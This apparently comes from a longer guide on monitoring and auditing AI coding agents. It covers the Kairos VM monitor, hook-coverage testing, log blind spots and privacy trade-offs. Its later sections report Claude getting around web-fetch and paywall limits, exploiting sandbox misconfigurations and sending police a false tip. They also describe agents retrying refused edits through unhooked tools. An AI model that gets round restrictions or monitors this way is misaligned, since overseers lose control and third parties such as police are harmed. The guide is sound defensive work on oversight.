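*Kairos*, from October 2026, can stop an agent's effects as well as record them. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Only three channels cross the boundary: the project folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task. A file edit by one of the agent's tools and a write by a program started deep within a test run both reach the monitor as file operations, so the monitor doesn't need a hook to see either one.

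The monitor releases effects that the customer's policy allows and refuses those that a rule forbids. It holds uncertain changes in a separate copy of the folder while the agent continues working, and a person or another AI model later decides whether to keep them. In the tested version, a failed or unreadable answer from that model counted as a refusal.

The file channel does not cover files elsewhere in the virtual machine, including the agent's installed tools and credentials. A program could read a credential there without producing a file event, though any attempt to send it out would still cross the network channel. *Kairos* also assumes that the model's provider is trustworthy. The monitor decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it, so it does not protect a customer who is worried about what the vendor receives.

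The researchers measured an average cost of 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per network request, which they consider negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. That is fair for a single edit. For the illustrative test run that opened 9,400 files, the delay would be

9,400 × 0.0019 ≈ 18 seconds,

if every file were in the project folder and opening one cost as much as the average operation. This is far less than the 16 minutes in the earlier example of a hook on every file, but a developer whose agent runs the tests dozens of times would notice it.

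*Kairos* reports that its monitor reduced successful prompt injection attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. The agent still completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection. When the monitor refused every uncertain effect instead of deferring it, the agent completed only 42.7%. On a different benchmark, where an attacker rewrote the hidden instructions to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

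Those benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so no real files or requests crossed the boundary. Instead, an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event that included the tool's name and arguments. In real use, the monitor would receive only paths, destinations and contents, and *Kairos* acknowledges that these support fewer kinds of rule. The attack figures therefore test how the monitor makes decisions, and the timings test the real boundary. It is still unknown how good the monitor's decisions would be with only the information available at that boundary.

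### What the added records still miss

Layers on the customer's side can record only what crosses the connection to a remote tool. A decrypting proxy can record the request to a remote MCP server and the reply, but not the e-mails that the server sends in between. Only the server operator's logs cover those e-mails, and the customer needs a contract or an audit interface to obtain the logs.

A program can also encrypt a file before sending it, in which case a proxy that removes the network encryption records only the encrypted file. The process record may show that the program read a customer list shortly beforehand, which is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the list was in the file.

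Most of these records do not show why the agent acted. Deleting a folder produces the same system calls whether the user requested it, the model misunderstood the user, or the agent followed instructions on a web page. Prompts and model responses help distinguish these cases, so OpenAI checks the agent's logs after an endpoint alert. This evidence is still indirect, because a model's stated reason for an action may be incomplete or wrong.

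The volume of data causes a different kind of blind spot, in which a record exists but nobody finds it in time. The illustrative test run produced 9,493 entries for processes, files and connections. If 100 developers each had an agent run it 20 times a day, the total would be

9,493 × 2,000 ≈ 19 million entries a day.

Leaving out file reads would reduce each run to 93 entries and the day's total to 186,000, but the record would not show whether a program had read a secret. A customer could instead record reads only in folders listed as containing sensitive data, which works as long as the list is accurate and nobody copies the data elsewhere.

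CrowdStrike says agents generate "orders of magnitude more telemetry" than people or traditional applications, a claim it uses to promote its own storage over competitors'. Whatever the size of the increase, searching old records is laborious. Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity tests, for example, involved more than 141,000 items, according to Axios.

### The cost to developers' privacy

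A record detailed enough to explain an agent's actions can also show what the developer using it asked, how often they made mistakes, when they worked and what they were trying to learn. Anthropic's event log includes the developer's e-mail address when they sign in with a Claude account. Anthropic's compliance transcripts contain prompts, responses and the text of files, without masking passwords or personal data. The company keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years unless the customer sets a different period.

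The event log collects less by default. Claude Code leaves out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless the customer turns them on, and Anthropic advises doing so only if the receiving system is approved for such sensitive content. OpenAI turned on prompt logging for its own staff. Without the prompts, an investigator can tell which tools ran and for how long, but often not why, so getting a useful explanation means giving up some privacy.

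Where a monitor sits affects how much unrelated activity it collects. A proxy that decrypts everything on a laptop may also record a developer's private messages and banking. AgentSight filters system events to those from the agent's process tree, and a monitor around a virtual machine records only what the agent does inside it. For a company that wants to monitor agents broadly without monitoring its staff in general, running agents in their own environment is better than adding more sensors to the whole laptop.

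A company can also separate the records by sensitivity. It might keep process starts, destinations and identifiers for every session, and store prompts and file contents for only a few weeks under tighter access, opening them only after an alert. The drawback is that some harm is discovered months later, after the text that would have explained it has been deleted.

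## Testing a claim of complete coverage

A customer can find effects that the hooks missed by comparing the hook log with an independent record of the same work. This comparison can't reveal effects missing from both, so measuring how much the hooks miss also requires some actions whose effects are known in advance.

### The procedure

1. State the effects that matter, in terms that someone can count. "Any change to a file in the project folder" will do, and so will "any connection to a server outside the company". "Anything risky" will not.
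2. List the paths to each effect. The inventory behind the product coverage table supplies the tools and features. A file can change through an editing tool, a shell command, a program that the command starts, a subagent or a background job, and each of these is a separate path.
3. Run known harmless actions through every path. One action might create a file with a random string in its name, and another might send the same kind of string to a server that the tester owns. The string makes the action easy to find in both logs without comparing times.
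4. Confirm each effect directly. The file should exist and the server should have received the request. If the agent used a different tool from the one the tester had in mind, the trial counts towards the path it really took.
5. Compare the hook log with the independent record, and explain every mismatch.
6. Repeat the test after every update to the runtime, the operating system, the handlers or the managed settings.

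The tests should run in an isolated environment, and the tester should check the isolation first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026, automated monitors reviewed transcripts of the company's recent model tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems.

The last step has to be automatic for a product that changes as often as Codex. A short set of tests can run on each release, and a larger random sample can run less often. The short set should also compare the vendor's current list of tools with the inventory, and fail if a tool is missing from the inventory until somebody adds it. A company that controls updates centrally can hold back each version until it passes.

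### A missed file edit

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), Markus Eisele describes finding a gap more or less by accident. Eisele asked Bob Shell, IBM's coding agent, to change one function in a small Java web application and adjust its test. A hook was supposed to reject edits outside two source folders, including any to the application's configuration file.

The agent made both edits, the test passed and nothing harmful happened. Eisele then read through the tool calls and found that neither edit had gone through the hook, because the matcher named `write_file` and the agent had used `apply_diff`.

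Eisele widened the matcher to four editing tools. The hook now fired, but it blocked an edit to a Java file that the policy allowed. The handler had refused the call because it did not find the tool's inputs in the field that the documentation specified. It worked once Eisele made it accept several possible field names. Eisele also made the handler resolve symbolic links before checking a path, because a link in an allowed folder could point to the protected file. The hook still did not cover shell commands, a gap Eisele accepted for a small experiment.

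A test that checked only whether the agent finished its task would have missed the first problem. The second was visible because the handler failed closed, blocking calls it could not read. If it had allowed those calls, the log would have shown the hook firing on every edit while the path rule did nothing. For a blocking hook, each path therefore needs at least two trials, one with an action the policy allows and one with an action it forbids.

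### Explaining the mismatches

| Hook log | Independent record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Present | A tool without a hook; a matcher that omits the tool; a handler that crashed or timed out; a child process; some other program on the machine |
| Present | Missing | A call that another handler denied; a command that failed before it changed anything; an effect on another machine; events that the monitor lost |
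| Present | Present, with different details | A handler that rewrote the inputs; a script that changed before it ran; file paths in different formats |
| Missing | Missing | A blind spot that both records share |

Only known actions can fill the last row. In ordinary use, nobody would know that there was anything to look for.

Depending on the explanation, the tester may make a repair, such as correcting a matcher, document an exception, or rely on another record for that path. "Some other program on the machine" deserves suspicion, because testers can easily use it to dismiss a child process that they failed to connect to the agent.

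### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the tester draws 300 actions at random from a list that reflects what the company's agents normally do, and the hooks report all 300. If the hooks miss a share *p* of such actions, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^300.

If the miss rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so a tester who sees no misses can put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this limit, so 3,000 clean trials would give a limit of 0.1%. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

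One per cent is not very strict. If each trial is one tool call, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a week could still have up to 100 of them go unreported.

The limit also applies only to the mix of actions in the list. Suppose background commands never reach the hook but make up only 0.5% of the list. The chance that 300 draws include none of them is 0.995^300, or about 22%, so a clean result would not be surprising. The limit would also be correct, since the true miss rate for that list is 0.5%. But if a team then starts using the agent to run web servers, and background commands rise to 20% of its actions, the hooks will miss 20%, even though the product hasn't changed.

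Spreading the trials evenly over the paths protects against this, at the price of a looser limit for each. With 15 paths and 20 clean trials on each, the limit for any one path is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

Many coverage gaps appear in every trial. A tool without a hook fails each time, so one trial per path and configuration will usually find the gap. Repetition is more useful for intermittent failures such as timeouts, but the trials have to vary the conditions that cause them, including input length and server load. Running 300 similar commands on one Mac does not test a Windows laptop without Git Bash.

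### Estimating what both logs missed

A tester can use known actions to test the paths, then study live use to see what agents really do with them. For live use, the tester can borrow a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

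The tester first has to convert both logs to the same unit. Their raw totals are not comparable, because a hook log may have one entry for `npm test` where the system's log has thousands. The unit might be "one file changed during one tool call", with duplicates removed. A hook entry would then count only if it identifies the file.

Suppose the hook log then holds 900 effects and the system log 950, with 880 in both.

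| | In the system log | Not in the system log |
|---|---|---|
| In the hook log | 880 | 20 |
| Not in the hook log | 70 | Unknown |

The two logs together contain 880 + 20 + 70 = 970 effects. Of the 950 in the system log, 880 also appear in the hook log, which suggests that the hook log captures 880 / 950, or about 92.6%, of all effects. If its 900 entries are 92.6% of the total, the total is

900 × 950 / 880 ≈ 972.

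The estimate therefore adds only about two effects to the 970 that appear in at least one log. It also depends on accurate matching. If ten of the 880 matches were wrong, the true overlap would be 870 and the estimate would rise to 983.

The larger problem is that the method assumes an effect missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. This assumption often fails for hook logs and system logs. For example, both can miss changes that a remote MCP server makes to its own files. If both logs missed 80 such changes, the real total would be about 1,050, but the estimate would still be 972 because none of the figures used to calculate it would change. The hook log's true coverage would be 900 / 1,050, or about 86%, not 92.6%.

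More generally, when both logs tend to miss the same effects, they also tend to capture the same ones, so they overlap more than they would by chance. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. If the hooks mainly report requests to remote services while the monitor mainly reports local file changes, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

A tester can help detect the first error by performing known actions. If the tester makes 20 marked changes through a remote server and neither log contains any of them, the figure of 972 doesn't cover changes made that way. The tester can then exclude such changes from the stated unit or get the server operator's log.

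### A corrected count of paths

Any claim to cover every path also depends on how the paths are counted. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) gives an unusually open example. Son built a check on agents' tool calls into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Its agents run in a WebAssembly sandbox, which lets a program use only a fixed list of functions that the system offers.

The first version of the paper claimed that the check covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. Son withdrew that claim in the July 2026 revision. A rebuilt test program, run inside the operating system, had counted 59 paths, and the check covered 43 of them.

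| Surface | Paths | Checked | No check needed, according to Son | Unchecked, though they reach a protected resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The claim holds up for the sandbox functions and the MCP tools. Every sandbox function with a side effect goes through the check, and the other three only read information such as the list of tools. The test program submitted a trial call to the check for each of the 20 MCP tools, without running the tool, and the check returned a verdict every time. The program also confirmed that the check denied a dangerous call.

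Complete mediation fails for the system calls because 13 of them have no check. Two of these only read descriptive data, and five touch no protected resource. The other six store or fetch data or pass messages, and Son has put off adding checks to them until a later stage of development.

The percentage covered depends on which paths should be counted. The check covers 43 of all 59 paths (73%), or 43 of the 49 that Son considers in need of a check (88%). Neither figure measures the share of an agent's effects that are checked, since an agent may use one path a thousand times a day and another never.

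Son also limits the surviving claim to calls that finish before the agent continues, and assumes that the WebAssembly compiler isolates programs correctly and that the kernel has no exploitable flaw. Checking every path also does not guarantee that each decision is correct. In a set of 101 test calls, the full system allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

Some accuracy and speed figures in the first version came from program output that Son had not saved, and the revision replaces them with archived measurements. A customer should likewise keep the list of paths, the product versions and both raw logs from every test. If the runtime's source code is public, static checking of the kind researchers used on kernel hooks can help build the list of paths.

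### Testing decisions, helpers and faults

Son's test program tested whether each path has a check. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) also tested whether the check gives the same answer on different paths and what happens when something breaks. Metis is an agent runtime that records permission decisions, results and other steps as separate events. Yu argues that a permission check must report which paths to an effect it actually covers.

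In one test, Yu declared the correct permission decision for ten cases and compared it with the runtime's decision across five ways of making a call. All ten matched. The test checked only decisions, so it did not show that a tool's effects stayed within what the runtime had approved. The sample was also small. Ten matches in ten random trials would only have put the error rate below about 26%, and Yu chose these cases rather than drawing them at random.

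Yu also tested helper agents, which are supposed to have less authority than the agent that starts them. Metis gives each helper a copy of the permission check and a shortened list of tools. With both protections in place, the runtime blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that could have let the helper exceed its authority. When Yu removed both protections, the runtime allowed the action and showed the helper all five tools.

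Removing the protections matters because it shows that the test can fail. A coverage test needs the same control. The tester can switch off a hook, run a known action and confirm that the comparison reports a miss. Otherwise, a script that matches the logs too loosely could report perfect coverage even when the hooks miss actions.

Yu also ran ten fault cases, which showed that Metis does not guarantee a unique identifier for each call and cannot undo an effect that has already happened. Duplicate identifiers could spoil a comparison of logs, because a tester who joins records by identifier might count two calls as one. Including them among the seeded actions would be worthwhile for any runtime.

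For four past defects, Yu kept tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A customer can keep such a test for every gap it finds, to catch updates that reopen it. These tests still depend on the tools' own declarations, and Yu does not claim that Metis protects against a tool that misreports its side effects.

### A path that nobody listed

Neither calculation covers a path that is missing from the inventory and both logs, because the random trials never use it and its effects do not appear in either total. Live comparison can reveal an unlisted path only if one of the logs records it.

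Anthropic had a similar problem in the investigation behind its July 2026 disclosure. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

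The transcript of the fourth incident was not among the 141,000 transcripts, so reading those more carefully would not have found it. The mistake was in the list, and preparing the records for an outsider revealed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

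Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible control, but four successes are weak evidence. Even if the four had been a random sample of incidents, finding them all would only have put the miss rate below about 53%. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like. An incident with none of the signs the first scan looked for would not have reached the review.

### Agents that respond to a check

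Both calculations assume that the agent keeps using the same paths in the same proportions. A blocking hook can change that, because the agent may try something else when the hook refuses an action.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviour of this kind. In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in the report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete the task as given.

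Suppose an agent makes 98% of its file changes with a hooked editing tool and 2% with an unhooked one. A log-only trial would correctly show that the hooks cover 98% of those changes. Once the handler starts refusing some edits, the agent may retry them with the unhooked tool. The successful retries won't appear in the hook log, even though they are the changes the customer most wanted to stop.

The tester can look for this by refusing the first attempt in some trials and using the independent record to follow what the agent does next. The results show how one model responded to one set of refusals. The next model may respond differently, which is a reason to repeat the test when the model changes, even if the runtime does not. If an agent could recognise the trials and behave differently in them, clean results would not apply to its ordinary work, however many there were.

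### What the records captured and when someone noticed

One case from the October report also shows that an action can be recorded long before anyone notices it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through a police form. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms.

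Anthropic's records evidently captured the action in detail, since it could quote the message and state that the model had left the name and contact fields empty. But it did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October.

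The police also had a record of the tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it among the website's submissions. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Two organisations therefore held independent records of the same action for more than two months, but the police had no reason to look for theirs.

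The action was in the records, and Anthropic explained it by the model's behaviour and the instructions it had, so the incident does not demonstrate a failure of hooks. A test that measured only coverage would have counted the incident as a success.

A customer should therefore also measure how long a known action takes to appear in the log, raise an alert and come to a person's attention. The customer should run some of these tests without warning the security team, since people look harder when they expect a test. For actions that should raise an alert, the customer could report the median delay and how many went unnoticed for, say, a week.

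Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases in the report when the company tested them, according to Bot Mutiny. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The known cases are a good test of whether the same problems could return, but testing whether the monitoring catches similar behaviors requires cases that the tools' developers have not seen. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, responded to the disclosure by calling for independent third-party verification. Outside testers could supply those new cases and might also list paths that the developers had not considered.
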